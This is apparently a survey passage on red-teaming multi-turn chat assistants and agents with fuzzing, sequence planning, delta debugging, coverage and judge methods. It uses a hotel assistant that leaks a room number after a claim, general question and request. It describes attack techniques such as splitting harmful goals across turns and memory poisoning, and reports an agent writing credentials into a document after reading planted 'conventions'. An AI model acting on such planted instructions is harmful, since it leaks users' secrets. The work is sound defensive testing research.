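- R, C, G, C
- R, R, C, G

This set includes all nine pairs of types for any two turns, but the room number isn't disclosed in any of the conversations. The failure depends on three messages, so the tester needs t = 3. That takes 27 tests instead of 81, and at least one must begin with C, G, R. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports that software failures typically involve one or two parameters, and generally fewer than six, so a tester who covered only the typical number would miss this failure.

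### How protocol fuzzers combine a model with mutation

Protocol testers often use one component to choose the sequence and another to fill in the messages. Gascon, Wressnegger and colleagues, in *PULSAR*, did this for programs whose protocol and code are not public. Their tool works in three stages:

1. It groups recorded messages into types and estimates which type follows each pair of preceding messages. It then simplifies the resulting Markov model into a state machine.
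2. It builds message templates that separate the constant parts from the variable fields. It also infers rules for filling the fields, such as copying a username from an earlier message.
3. It plays one side of the connection and steers towards the part of the model with the most untried fields. There it fills a field with an overlong string or invalid characters.

After learning from 987 recorded sessions of the file transfer protocol FTP, PULSAR triggered all six known memory errors in a commercial client and two new ones. In one case, the client crashed on an overlong reply to its request for a file list, but only if it had entered "active mode" earlier. After learning from 512 sessions of a chat protocol, PULSAR also reproduced a known crash in the messaging program Pidgin.

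Gascon and colleagues acknowledge that PULSAR can't model paths missing from the recordings. It also uses only the previous two messages, which in a chat make up a single turn, so it would not retain an early claim at the hotel.

More recent fuzzers use a language model to supply the missing knowledge. In *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations*, Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read a protocol's documentation, choose important message types, and write a short program that generates random sequences of them. A separate program filled in each message's contents. After each batch of tests, the language model received the failure statistics and could add or remove a message type.

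The method found 12 potential bugs in three programs and none in two others. Eight were missing length checks in one program, so they concerned the contents of messages more than their order. In three runs against another target, the method caused the first crash in 9 percent less time than an older tool with a hand-built model.

The method's clearest advantage was that it used 5,980 tokens in one hour, while a competing method that used a language model to write the messages themselves used 216,596. A chat tester can save tokens in the same way when planning sequences, but still needs a language model to write messages that fit the conversation.

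### A plan of message types, then the words

For chat, the first layer uses any of the methods above to produce an abstract plan, such as C, G, R. In the second layer, a language model writes the user's messages one at a time, given the next message type, its definition, some facts about the invented user and the conversation so far. If the assistant answers C by asking for the guest's surname, the model can give the surname and then ask about breakfast, which keeps the conversation coherent without changing the plan.

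The facts keep the user consistent. *FloCA* (2026) describes a simulated user that responds to each reply but must keep to facts taken from an annotated dialogue. *ChatChecker* (2025) notes that simulated users are mostly cooperative, so the writer also needs instructions to be difficult where the plan calls for it.

Fainman and colleagues generated each whole conversation with a single call to a language model, which costs less than generating it turn by turn. Automatic checks rejected only about 2.3 percent of the results. But the model also wrote the assistant's side, which works for training data but not for testing a real assistant.

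The main risk is that a message won't match its intended type. A writer asked for C may produce "I'm her sister, which room is she in?", which is both C and R. If the assistant refuses and drops the claim, the next two messages get safe replies, and the tester records a pass for C, G, R without having tested that sequence. The writer may also soften R to "Is she staying with you?", which the assistant can answer without giving a room number, so the test again looks like a pass.

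These errors accumulate over a conversation. If each message independently has a 95 percent chance of matching its planned type, 86 percent of three-turn conversations follow the plan throughout, but only 60 percent of ten-turn conversations do.

A tester can reduce the problem by having a second model label each message without access to the plan. If the label differs from the plan, the writer tries again before the message goes to the assistant. If this check caught four in five mismatches and never rejected a correct message, about 90 percent of ten-turn conversations would follow the plan. The tester should also label a sample by hand, because the writer and the checker may make the same mistakes. Sending each written R in a new conversation helps too, since the assistant should refuse it there. However, a strict check removes the kinds of hints and half-claims that real users write,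 and some failures may depend on them.

### ASEval: executable tests for agents

For an AI agent, a test also needs files, tools and a record of what the agent did. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a test case as a procedure that sets up the workspace, a script of user messages, an injection plan and a target risk. The injection plan lists which messages to change and which tool results to replace.

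ASEval first has three language models write harmless multi-turn tasks, from file management to data analysis. It runs each task's setup procedure to check that it works, and removes near-duplicates. One of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, then turns the remaining tasks into security tests using perturbation operators, which are rules for altering whole conversations. The baseline operators are 22 techniques from earlier research on language models. Another 12 exploit features of agents by spreading a harmful objective over several turns, placing it in a file or saved memory, or hiding it among legitimate work.

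This produced 742 harmless conversations and 1,512 security tests, averaging 3.46 turns. Ma and colleagues ran each security test three times on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer, with eleven language models. A language model with access to the full record of the agent's actions judged whether the risk had materialised.

| | Baseline operators | Agent-specific operators |
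|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed in at least one of three runs, average | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| Tests that failed in all three runs, average | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| At least one failure, GPT-5.4 (lowest) | 4.2% | 15.2% |
| At least one failure, Qwen3.5-35B (highest) | 45.3% | 77.7% |

More than half of the tests that failed at least once did not fail every time, so a single run would have missed many of them. The agents completed most of the harmless tasks, which suggests that broken setups did not cause the failures.

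Tests that spread the harmful content over several turns failed at least once in 51.3 percent of cases, compared with 40.9 percent when it was in one user message and 13.6 percent when it was in one tool result. The three groups also used different operators, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference.

One case shows why an agent's state should include its stored data. In the third turn, the agent read a workspace file and saved the file's "conventions" to memory. Nothing looked wrong in the fourth turn, but when asked for a routine document in the fifth, the agent wrote credentials into it. All eleven models failed this test.

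ASEval writes its user messages before the run, so they can't adapt to the agent's replies. This makes the tests easy to repeat and works well for tasks in which the user mostly gives instructions. It works less well for open conversation, because if the agent asks an unexpected question, the remaining messages can no longer make sense.

### Shortening a conversation that failed

A failing generated conversation often contains messages unrelated to the failure. Delta debugging, a method by Zeller and Hildebrandt, removes them. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes the procedure. A program divides the failing input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed in turn. If a shorter version still fails, the program continues with that version. If none does, it divides the input into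 smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

Suppose the hotel assistant discloses at the end of G, R, C, C, G, G, C, R. It doesn't disclose when given only a half or a quarter of the conversation, but it still does when the first quarter is removed, leaving C, C, G, G, C, R. The program then removes a C, a G and another C, which leaves C, G, R. Removing any of these three messages prevents the disclosure, so the search ends after 18 different conversations and 53 turns.

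As described earlier, Wei and colleagues shortened attacks only by removing messages from the beginning. That method couldn't shorten C, G, G, G, R, because the claim comes first. Delta debugging, however, would remove two of the general questions.

The algorithm assumes that the test is monotone, which *SkillReducer* (2026) explains means that adding elements to a failing input never makes it pass. The hotel assistant violates this assumption because it discloses after C, G, R but not after C, R, G, R, where the refusal drops the claim. On such a system, the algorithm can discard a part that contains the failure, or stop before it reaches the shortest failing conversation.

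Random replies are a bigger problem. If a conversation leads to a disclosure 20 percent of the time, an equally dangerous shorter version will look safe in 80 percent of single runs. Valle and colleagues therefore ran each candidate 30 times and kept it only if it failed in the same way and about as often as the original. With 30 runs per candidate, the hotel search would take 1,590 turns. Their faster versions try each candidate once and use 30 runs only for those that need confirmation. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, though the experiments used a lift controller and two robots, not chatbots.

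The shorter version must also reproduce the same failure. *VERSE* (2026) reports on 298 failed agent runs, of which 78.9 percent could be shortened. The median run needed only 8 of its 129 steps to fail exactly the same tests. In one example, the original run failed 14 tests, and the program rejected a 12-step version that failed only five of them. At the hotel, a short conversation that reveals the guest's telephone number would be a new finding rather than a shorter version of the original failure.

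Removing a turn can leave a later message without context, such as "yes, the second one" after the question has been removed. The writer model could reword the message, but then a change in the result might come from the new wording rather than the removal. To separate the two, the tester can first shorten the conversation using its original wording, then have the writer model produce twenty new versions with the same sequence of message types. If most of them fail, that sequence is probably enough to cause the failure. If only the original fails, its exact wording probably matters.

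## Choosing which states to explore and measuring coverage

A tester with a limited budget has to decide which states to test most and when to stop. Many protocol fuzzers choose states by recording what each test reached in the server and using that feedback to pick the next test. Researchers have measured how much this feedback helps on servers, and some of their results carry over to chat systems.

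### How AFLNet chooses its next test

Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, presented a fuzzer that starts from recorded sessions between a client and a server and keeps altering them. AFLNet uses the status codes in the server's replies as its states. In the file transfer protocol FTP, for example, 331 means that the server is waiting for a password, 230 that the user has logged in, and 530 that the user is not logged in. AFLNet also tracks which branches of the server's code each test runs, where a branch is one of the directions a program can take at a decision. It repeats four steps:

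1. It picks a state, at first at random. Later it favours states that few tests have reached and states where earlier tests led to something new.
2. It picks a recorded sequence of messages that reaches this state.
3. It splits the sequence into an opening that reaches the state, a middle part that the server receives while in that state, and the remaining messages. It then alters the middle part by inserting, deleting, repeating or replacing messages, or by corrupting some of their bytes.
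4. It resets the server and sends the whole altered sequence. If the server crashes, AFLNet saves the sequence as a failure. If the sequence reaches a new state, transition or branch, AFLNet adds it to the collection for further changes. Otherwise it discards the sequence.

Suppose the only recording is of a user who logs in, creates a directory, uploads a file and quits. AFLNet picks state 331. The opening is the username message, and the middle part is the password message. AFLNet changes the password, so the server replies with 530 and rejects the commands that follow. State 530 wasn't in the recording, so AFLNet keeps the new sequence. It sends the remaining messages after every change because the effect may show only in a later reply.

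AFLNet covered 60 percent more branches on average across two servers than BooFuzz, a fuzzer that works from a handwritten description of the protocol. AFLNet also found two critical security flaws in Live555, a video streaming server.

That comparison doesn't show how much the states contributed, because the two fuzzers differ in many ways. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested the parts of AFLNet separately by running different versions of it on 12 servers, ten times each for 24 hours. Adding state feedback to code feedback increased the number of observed state transitions on all but one server, but average branch coverage rose by only 0.01 percent. On OpenSSH, transitions rose from about 94 to 30,481, while branch coverage fell by 1.1 percent.

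State feedback without code feedback is the closer comparison for a chat system, because a tester usually can't see the code and a language model runs nearly the same code for every message. On six of the 12 servers, state feedback alone covered significantly more code than no feedback. On two others, it reached the same coverage about four and six times faster. It made almost no difference on the remaining four, where AFLNet observed few states (only three on one server).

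### Better ways to recognise a state

AFLNet's states are crude because they are based on status codes, which often describe only the latest request. *STATEAFL* (Natella, 2021) gives the example of two web requests, one that reads a page and one that submits data. Both can receive the code 200, although the second may have changed what the server stores. Some protocols, including TLS, have no such codes.

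Natella's fuzzer, StateAFL, identifies states from the server's memory instead. After each exchange, it takes a snapshot of the data that outlasts a single request, such as the user's login status and current directory, and gives similar snapshots the same state label. Testers don't have to write code to interpret each protocol's replies. On 13 servers, StateAFL matched or exceeded the code coverage and bug detection of earlier fuzzers. Natella also found that response codes produced redundant states, which wasted tests.

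Ba, Böhme and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing*, tracked a connection's state through the variables in which programmers store it. All 50 widely used protocol programs they examined had such variables, with named values such as INIT or READY. Their fuzzer, SGFuzz, stores the sequences of these values in a tree, which keeps different routes to the same value separate.

The web server H2O has to receive a request's header before its data. If a client sends the data first, the server runs the functions for both message types but never processes the data. Code coverage is almost the same in either order, so a fuzzer that uses only code coverage may discard the correct order as redundant. SGFuzz keeps it because the server's state changes differently.

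On eight programs, SGFuzz produced on average 34 times as many different state sequences as LibFuzzer, the fuzzer it extends. It also reached the same branch coverage more than twice as fast, exposed known stateful bugs about twice as fast and found 12 new bugs. This is good evidence that state feedback can help find bugs faster. But speed improved far less than the number of sequences did, so counting sequences greatly overstates the benefit.

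A developer could monitor a chat application's stored data and variables in the same way, but this wouldn't help with the hotel assistant, which has no variable for the claim.

*Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024) keeps AFLNet's status codes but uses a language model to supply knowledge of the protocol. Its tool, ChatAFL, asks GPT-3.5 for the format of each message type and for message types missing from the recordings. If 512 sequences in a row reveal nothing new, ChatAFL shows the language model the exchange so far and asks for a message that would change the server's state. In a trial on Live555, between 69 and 89 percent of the suggested messages changed the state, depending on the starting state.

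Compared with AFLNet, ChatAFL covered 47.6 percent more state transitions, 29.6 percent more states and 5.8 percent more code. It found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, three of which AFLNet also found. ChatAFL also sent better-formed messages, so the additional vulnerabilities can't be attributed to the extra states alone.

### Does it matter which state comes next?

AFLNet can choose its next state with the rule described above, at random, or by taking the states in turn. Liu, Pham and colleagues compared the three rules in AFLNet in *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance* (2021). They ran each rule five times for 24 hours on six servers. Average branch coverage differed by at most 1.15 percent, and coverage grew at a similar pace throughout.

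Liu and colleagues suspected that AFLNet's states were too coarse for any rule to work well. In one FTP example, a client requests a list of matching files, and the server runs much more code if the client has created some files first. AFLNet assigns state 250 in both cases. Openings that create no files therefore make the one that does look less valuable, just as the hotel's "helpful answer" label mixes safe histories with the unsafe one.

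They therefore built AFLNetLegion, which identifies a state by the whole series of status codes that led to it. These series form a tree. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly moves to the option with the highest score:

D/S + ρ·√(2 ln P / S)

S is the number of times the program has selected the option, D is the number of new code series it found by doing so, and P is the number of times it has selected the option's parent. The first part favours productive states, the second favours states with few tests, and ρ sets the balance between the two. With ρ = 1 and P = 12, a state with two discoveries in ten selections scores 0.90. One with no discoveries in two selections scores 1.58, so the program tries it next.

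On ten hard-to-reach pieces of file-matching code, AFLNetLegion at least doubled AFLNet's chance of success. It reached one of them in ten of 50 runs, while AFLNet reached it in only one of 50. But AFLNetLegion did not do significantly better overall on whole servers. It was less than 2.5 percent ahead on two servers, about level on three and 22 percent behind on OpenSSH.

Fewer than 1.2 percent of AFLNetLegion's tests on OpenSSH produced a new series of codes, compared with about half on another server, ProFTPD. With so few discoveries, the first part of the score was close to zero, and the program mostly chose the states it had visited least. Rare safety failures would cause the same problem if a chat tester rewarded only confirmed failures.

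Liu and colleagues thought the most serious obstacle was low speed. AFLNet and AFLNetLegion managed about 20 executions per second, hundreds of times fewer than fuzzers for stateless programs, so even a well-chosen state received too few tests. The servers also rejected many of the randomly altered messages. Genereux likewise notes in a master's thesis that making AFLNet faster has significantly increased code coverage. According to Meng and colleagues, another team tried a more sophisticated rule that treated choosing a state like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, but its fuzzer covered less code than AFLNet because it stopped reaching deep states.

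### What this means for a slow chat system

At 20 executions per second, AFLNet runs about 1.7 million sequences a day. AgentEval, which tests customer service agents, took about 2.3 seconds per model call. At that rate, running five-turn conversations one at a time, with one model call per turn, would complete about 7,500 a day. Running 230 conversations at once would match AFLNet's speed, but at AgentEval's 7,300 tokens per call, 1.7 million conversations would use about 63 billion tokens.

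Splitting 7,500 conversations evenly across 40 states gives fewer than 190 per state. If the tester repeats every test 20 times because the replies vary, that leaves about nine different tests per state, which is very little data for a selection rule that learns from past success. Taking the states in turn is a sensible start, and better state labels would probably help more than a better selection rule.

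The server results don't prove that the choice of state is unimportant for chat systems. A poor rule for choosing states can catch up over 1.7 million tests but not over 7,500. AFLNetLegion had a small lead in the first few minutes on three of the six servers, and a chat system would need about a day to run as many tests as a server runs in those minutes.

### Running the loop on conversations

For the hotel assistant, the recorded sessions are earlier conversations, and the states are labels for its replies. Suppose one recording is a claim followed by two general questions (C, G, G), and the tester picks the state "helpful answer". The opening is then C, G, and the middle part is the last G. If the program replaces the last G with a request for the room number (R), the assistant discloses the number.

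The same change to a recording of G, G leads only to a refusal, although it starts from a state with the same label. The current version of AFLNet favours short, fast sequences, so it would tend to choose G, G. A chat tester should keep several openings for each state and use them all, including the longer ones.

AFLNet also assumes that the same messages always produce the same states. If a labelling program mislabels 1 percent of replies, 1,000 five-turn conversations will contain about 50 wrong labels. The loop would keep many of these conversations because a wrong label often looks like a new behaviour. The tester can avoid this by repeating a conversation before adding it to the collection, but a real but rare behaviour may not reappear in a few repetitions.

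### Branching from a saved conversation

Many developer APIs accept the complete conversation history with each request, so a tester can save a conversation after any turn and try many continuations from that point. A service that keeps the session on its own servers may accept only new messages, in which case the tester has to replay the earlier turns for each continuation.

Suppose the tester wants to try 20 continuations of two turns each after a ten-turn opening. Replaying the opening each time takes 20 × 12 = 240 turns. Branching takes ten turns to create the opening and 40 for the continuations, for a total of 50. The saving in tokens is proportionally smaller because the model processes the saved history again at every turn. If all turns are equally long, branching processes about a third as much input text as replaying.

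Replaying also might not lead to the same state, because the assistant's replies vary. Branching removes this variation, so it is better for comparing two possible next messages.

Saved replies should come from the system under test, because a reply that the tester writes or edits may create a history that no user could reach. Even a history that the system did produce may be rare. If users who send the opening messages reach the saved history 10 percent of the time, and half of its continuations disclose the room number, this route leads to disclosure in 5 percent of complete conversations. Branching from the saved history alone would give 50 percent. A tester who finds a failure by branching should therefore also replay the conversation from the start.

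Restoring a saved conversation history doesn't restore data outside the conversation. If the assistant cancelled a booking in turn eight, the booking remains cancelled when the tester branches from turn seven, unless the tester also restores the database. Protocol fuzzers have a more complete solution. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) describes tools that take a snapshot of the running server and return to it, which avoids restarting the server and resending the opening messages.

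Leaving such data in place can be useful. SGFuzz lets some changes accumulate across connections to find bugs that depend on them. It can save every input since the program started, then shorten the list after a crash. For a chatbot with long-term memory, the equivalent would be a series of conversations on one account.

### Coverage on the hotel assistant

Coverage is the share of a defined set of targets that the tests have reached, so it depends heavily on which targets are chosen. The table compares five sets of tests on the hotel assistant. "True" states and transitions are those of the correct three-state machine, which a real tester wouldn't know. The next column treats the last reply as the state and counts pairs of last reply and next message, leaving out anything that follows a disclosure.

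| Tests | True states | True transitions | Last reply and next message | Room number disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, C and R in separate conversations | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 12 | No |
| C, G | 3 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 12 | No |
| All nine two-turn conversations | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 12 of 12 | No |
| C, G, R | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 12 | Yes |
| G, R, C, C, R, C, G, G, C, R | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 12 | Yes |

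The sequence C, G, R triggers the failure while covering only a quarter of the combinations the tester can see, whereas the nine two-turn conversations cover all of them without triggering it. Covering every true transition guarantees a disclosure here, but only because the machine is correct and the assistant always responds the same way.

### Does more coverage find more safety failures?

Results from protocols give mixed support for counting states and transitions. SGFuzz and ChatAFL both reached more of them and found more bugs, or found bugs faster. But Meng and colleagues found no clear relationship between state coverage and code coverage across their 12 servers. *AFL-ICP* (2026), on fuzzing industrial control protocols, similarly reports that ChatAFL covered slightly more branches than AFLNet on a program called OpENer, despite reaching far fewer states. For chat agents, AgentEval's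 higher boundary counts came with only slightly more confirmed faults. Counting states is therefore useful for finding neglected areas but is a poor measure of safety.

The labels would be more relevant if they described changes that bear on safety. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor that tracks how far a conversation has moved from its original subject, how much information it has disclosed and whether refusals have softened. A tester could use these measurements as coverage targets. Dividing each into low, medium and high gives 27 states, but some may be impossible to reach, so 100 percent coverage may not be possible.

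Another option is to test each pair of state and topic. At the hotel, the topics could be a guest's room number, telephone number, dates of stay and payment details. With three states, this makes 12 pairs, and 20 repetitions of each take 240 conversations. Testing the pairs would reveal an assistant that protects payment details in every state but gives out telephone numbers after a claim. With 40 states and 20 topics, 20 repetitions of each pair take 16,000 conversations.

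*CompanionSafe* (2026) tests AI companions on a related grid of safety categories and conversation lengths. One language model plays a user who pressures the companion model, which isn't told that it is being tested. The researchers generated 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns). But length is only a rough substitute for state, since two seven-turn conversations can leave a model in very different states.

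The evidence for testing state-topic pairs is indirect. Larsen found that the stability of refusals varied greatly by topic, and other experiments showed that earlier turns can change the reply to the same request. It's therefore reasonable to vary both together, but it's still unclear whether this finds more failures than the same amount of testing on random conversations.

Testers with access to a model's internals can also measure coverage of its activations. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, did this for single prompts. They first gave a model 100 harmful prompts and recorded the activations in its middle layers. From these they calculated the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. For a new prompt x, the score along direction j is

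fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the prompt's activations, μ is the average over the 100 prompts and vⱼ is the direction. One of their coverage measures is the share of directions in which at least one test scores above a threshold. Another divides the space into 32 regions and counts how many the tests reach.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues checked whether these new measures respond to useful tests. Older measures count individual neurons, the small computing units of a network. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised neuron coverage by an average of 21.6 percent on one benchmark and 43.3 percent on another. On the first benchmark, the new measures rose by only 0.8 percent. On the second, the number of regions reached rose by 13.2 percent when ordinary harmful prompts were added and by 26.8 percent when successful attacks were added.

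So successful attacks tended to reach new regions, at least on the three small models in the main experiments. That doesn't establish that tests chosen to reach new regions will find more failures. The paper does report that its measures helped select successful and varied attack prompts. This is the most direct evidence that any of these coverage measures helps find safety failures, but it concerns single prompts.

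For conversations, a tester could calculate the scores after each turn. The measures are designed to ignore harmless prompts, so they could miss a message like the hotel's general question, which looks harmless but turns a claim into a settled fact.

### When to stop

A tester can estimate what remains unseen from how often new behaviours still appear. Suppose each conversation's behaviour is its series of reply labels. If the tester has run n conversations, and f₁ of the behaviours occurred exactly once, then the chance that the next conversation shows an unseen behaviour is about

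f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If we remove one conversation, its behaviour is missing from the others only if it occurred exactly once. That is true of f₁ of the n conversations, so we estimate the chance that the next conversation shows a new behaviour as f₁/n. If six behaviours each occurred exactly once in 200 conversations, the estimate is 3 percent.

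Behaviours can remain undiscovered even when the estimate is zero. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

The estimate also applies only to the way the tester generates conversations. Suppose a tester sends the hotel assistant 300 isolated prompts, 100 of each type. The tester sees three behaviours, each 100 times, so the estimate is zero even though the disclosure remains unseen. ChatAFL had the same problem in practice. When its ordinary changes stop revealing anything new, it prompts the language model for a message. Adding this step raised its speed from 4.6 to 6.1 times that of AFLNet, so there was still more to find in the server when the ordinary changes stopped producing discoveries.

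The formula also assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same source, but a feedback loop changes what it sends after each discovery. One new opening can lead to many more behaviours that the earlier results gave no sign of. To get a valid estimate, the tester can pause the loop and run a separate sample with fixed rules.

The choice of labels also affects the estimate. Very detailed labels keep it near 100 percent, while very broad ones can hide a dangerous reply by grouping it with safe ones. Labelling errors make the estimate too high because they add behaviours that occur only once.

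The estimate also does not separate harmful behaviours from harmless ones. The unseen 3 percent might be entirely harmless, while a serious failure might account for far less than 3 percent. A tester could reasonably stop using one generator when every reachable state-topic pair has had its planned repetitions and a separate sample gives an estimate below, for example, 1 percent. The remaining budget would then be better spent on a different generator or more detailed labels.

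## Judging a conversation and estimating the chance of failure

A protocol fuzzer can detect many failures without interpreting the server's replies, because a server that crashes stops responding. A chatbot that gives a prohibited answer keeps running, and its reply may look much like a permitted one. The tester therefore needs an oracle based on the meaning of the conversation. Such oracles make mistakes, and the chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so a test result is usually an estimate of the probability of failure.

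### A judge that reads the whole conversation

The most common oracle is a judge, a language model that receives a conversation and a policy and returns a verdict. A tester can give it only the last reply, each turn separately, or the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks the hotel assistant which floor a guest is on, then whether the room is next to the lift, then which side of the corridor it is on. Each answer may pass when judged separately, but together they identify the room. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes such failures as invisible by construction to any check that scores one exchange at a time.

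If the judge gives a risk score, the tester also has to choose the score that counts as a failure. The same paper recommends setting this threshold on harmless conversations, and uses 1,000 multi-turn chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The tester picks a threshold that gives few enough false alarms on these chats, and only then measures how many bad conversations the judge detects. Otherwise, a judge can get a high detection rate by flagging almost everything.

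### A rule over the sequence

Some policies can be written as rules about the order of events. One such rule for the hotel is that after the assistant has refused a request for the room number (R), it must keep refusing until the user's authority changes. Authority changes when the application records a successful verification. The user's own claim to be a relative (C) doesn't count. A small state machine, called a monitor, can check the rule:

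| Monitor state | Assistant refuses R | Application records verification | Assistant gives room number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal yet | Go to "refused" | Go to "verified" | Stay |
| Refused | Stay | Go to "verified" | Report a violation |
| Verified | Stay | Stay | Stay |

In the conversation R, C, G, R, where G is a general question, the monitor moves to "refused" in the first turn and reports a violation in the last. But the monitor reports nothing for C, G, R, because the assistant never refused. A stricter rule, that the assistant must not give the number before verification, covers both conversations.

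The weaker rule is useful when the tester doesn't know the right answer, because it only requires the assistant to be consistent. But the first refusal may have been a mistake. If a user asks how to kill a process, gets a refusal and explains that the process is a computer program, the assistant should then help. The rule suits requests where permission depends on who is asking, but not requests where an explanation can justify a different answer.

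Rules can also include deadlines. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) translates traffic laws into monitors for a simulated self-driving car. One law requires the car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when both conditions hold and reports a violation if the car hasn't moved by the end. A chat tester could similarly require the assistant to mention a crisis line within two replies after a user first mentions suicidal intent.

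A program can apply these rules without error, but it needs labels for refusals, disclosures and requests. A language model usually has to supply those labels, so the rules replace one broad judgement with several narrow ones.

### Comparing two conversations

A metamorphic relation specifies how the results of two related tests should compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct result of either. At the hotel, a question about breakfast (G) shouldn't change how the assistant treats R. The assistant refuses R directly after C but grants it after C and G, which breaks the relation. The method can't find a failure that affects both conversations equally. The assistant gives out the room number both after C, G and after C, G, G, so comparing these two conversations doesn't reveal the failure.

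When replies vary, the tester has to compare rates over repeated runs. If the assistant refuses 90 percent of the time in both conversations, a single run of each will still give different results 18 percent of the time.

*MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) automated this kind of test for question answering. The program shuffles, removes or repeats questions, or combines these changes, in 500 conversations from CoQA, a public collection in which one person asks questions about a short text and another answers them.

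Such changes can alter what a question means. "How old is he?" might refer to Alex in the original conversation and to Bob after a shuffle. MORTAR therefore has a language model rewrite both versions so that each makes sense alone, and then answer them. It compares the two questions, and the two answers, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If the average similarity is at least 0.8, MORTAR treats the question as unchanged. It then applies four relations:

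- If the question is unchanged, the system's answer should resemble the original correct answer.
- If the question has changed, the answer should differ from the original one.
- All answers to unchanged versions of a question should resemble one another.
- Answers to unchanged versions should differ from answers to changed ones.

Guo and colleagues tested eight systems, from a model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5. MORTAR found an average of 4.89 violations per test conversation, 51 percent more than METAL, the better of two methods that alter only single questions. GPT-5 broke a relation in about 21 percent of checks. MORTAR found 164 percent more violations than METAL in total, partly because it ran 3,500 test conversations and METAL ran 2,000.

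Two of the researchers then examined 120 of MORTAR's violations by hand and confirmed 75.8 percent as real faults, compared with 60.8 percent for METAL. The most common false alarms were correct answers that were too wordy to count as similar.

MORTAR tests the quality of answers, and the study did not measure whether systems gave prohibited replies. A safety version could compare labels such as "refused" and "disclosed", which would avoid the problem with wordy answers. It would still need a way to determine whether the user in an altered conversation is asking for the same thing and has the same authority.

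In one of the paper's smaller experiments, Guo and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120B, the model MORTAR uses for rewriting, to decide directly whether a question should have the same answer in two contexts. It identified only 4 percent of the changed contexts, while MORTAR's procedure identified 76 percent. Neither percentage is precise, because the figures imply that the sample of 141 questions included only about 25 changed contexts. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a judge may do better with small, defined tasks than with one overall verdict.

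### How often judges are wrong

Researchers measure a judge's errors by comparing its labels with human labels for some of the same conversations. A false positive is a safe conversation that the judge marks as a failure, and a false negative is a failure that the judge marks as safe.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge's verdicts with human labels on 279 multi-turn conversations from eight pairings of attacking and target models. The judge had a false-positive rate of about 12 percent and a false-negative rate of about 15 percent. The human labellers' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some conversations may have no clear right verdict.

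A judge's error rate can change greatly with the model under test. *MultiBreak* compared two judges' verdicts with human labels on conversations from five target models. The judges were Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, and a small GPT model.

| Target model | Llama Guard: agreement with people | Llama Guard: false positives | GPT judge: agreement with people | GPT judge: false positives |
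|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 77.2% | 60.0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 17.8% | 88.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0% | 91.3% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 2.4% |

The GPT judge agreed with people on 91 percent of the GPT-4.1-mini conversations but only 13 percent of the DeepSeek ones. It had no false positives on DeepSeek, so every disagreement there was a failure it missed. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge checked on one model will be as accurate on another. Some of the false-positive rates are uncertain because people marked most of the conversations as failures. At most 13 percent of the DeepSeek sample was safe, so the 60 percent false-positive rate comes from very few conversations.

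Such errors can determine a study's main result. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate on CoSafe, an older test set, was 1.9 percent with Llama Guard as the judge and 55.2 percent with the GPT judge, using one attempt per conversation.

A judge's errors can also depend on the state of the system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents that keep notes from earlier tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. A person labelled 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with the stored notes and one without.

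| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| False positives | 35 | 112 |
| False negatives | 4 | 2 |

Notes raised the share of unsafe replies by 11 percentage points according to the person's labels, and by 20 points according to the judge's verdicts. The notes did make the agents less safe, but the judge wrongly flagged more safe replies as unsafe when notes were present, which nearly doubled the apparent effect. Anyone who compares two states of a system should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately in each.

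Style alone can also make judges miss harmful responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as a different writing style, raised judges' false-negative rates by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. Conversations that lead a chatbot into fiction or role-play may therefore affect both the chatbot's behaviour and the judge's accuracy.

### False alarms over many attempts

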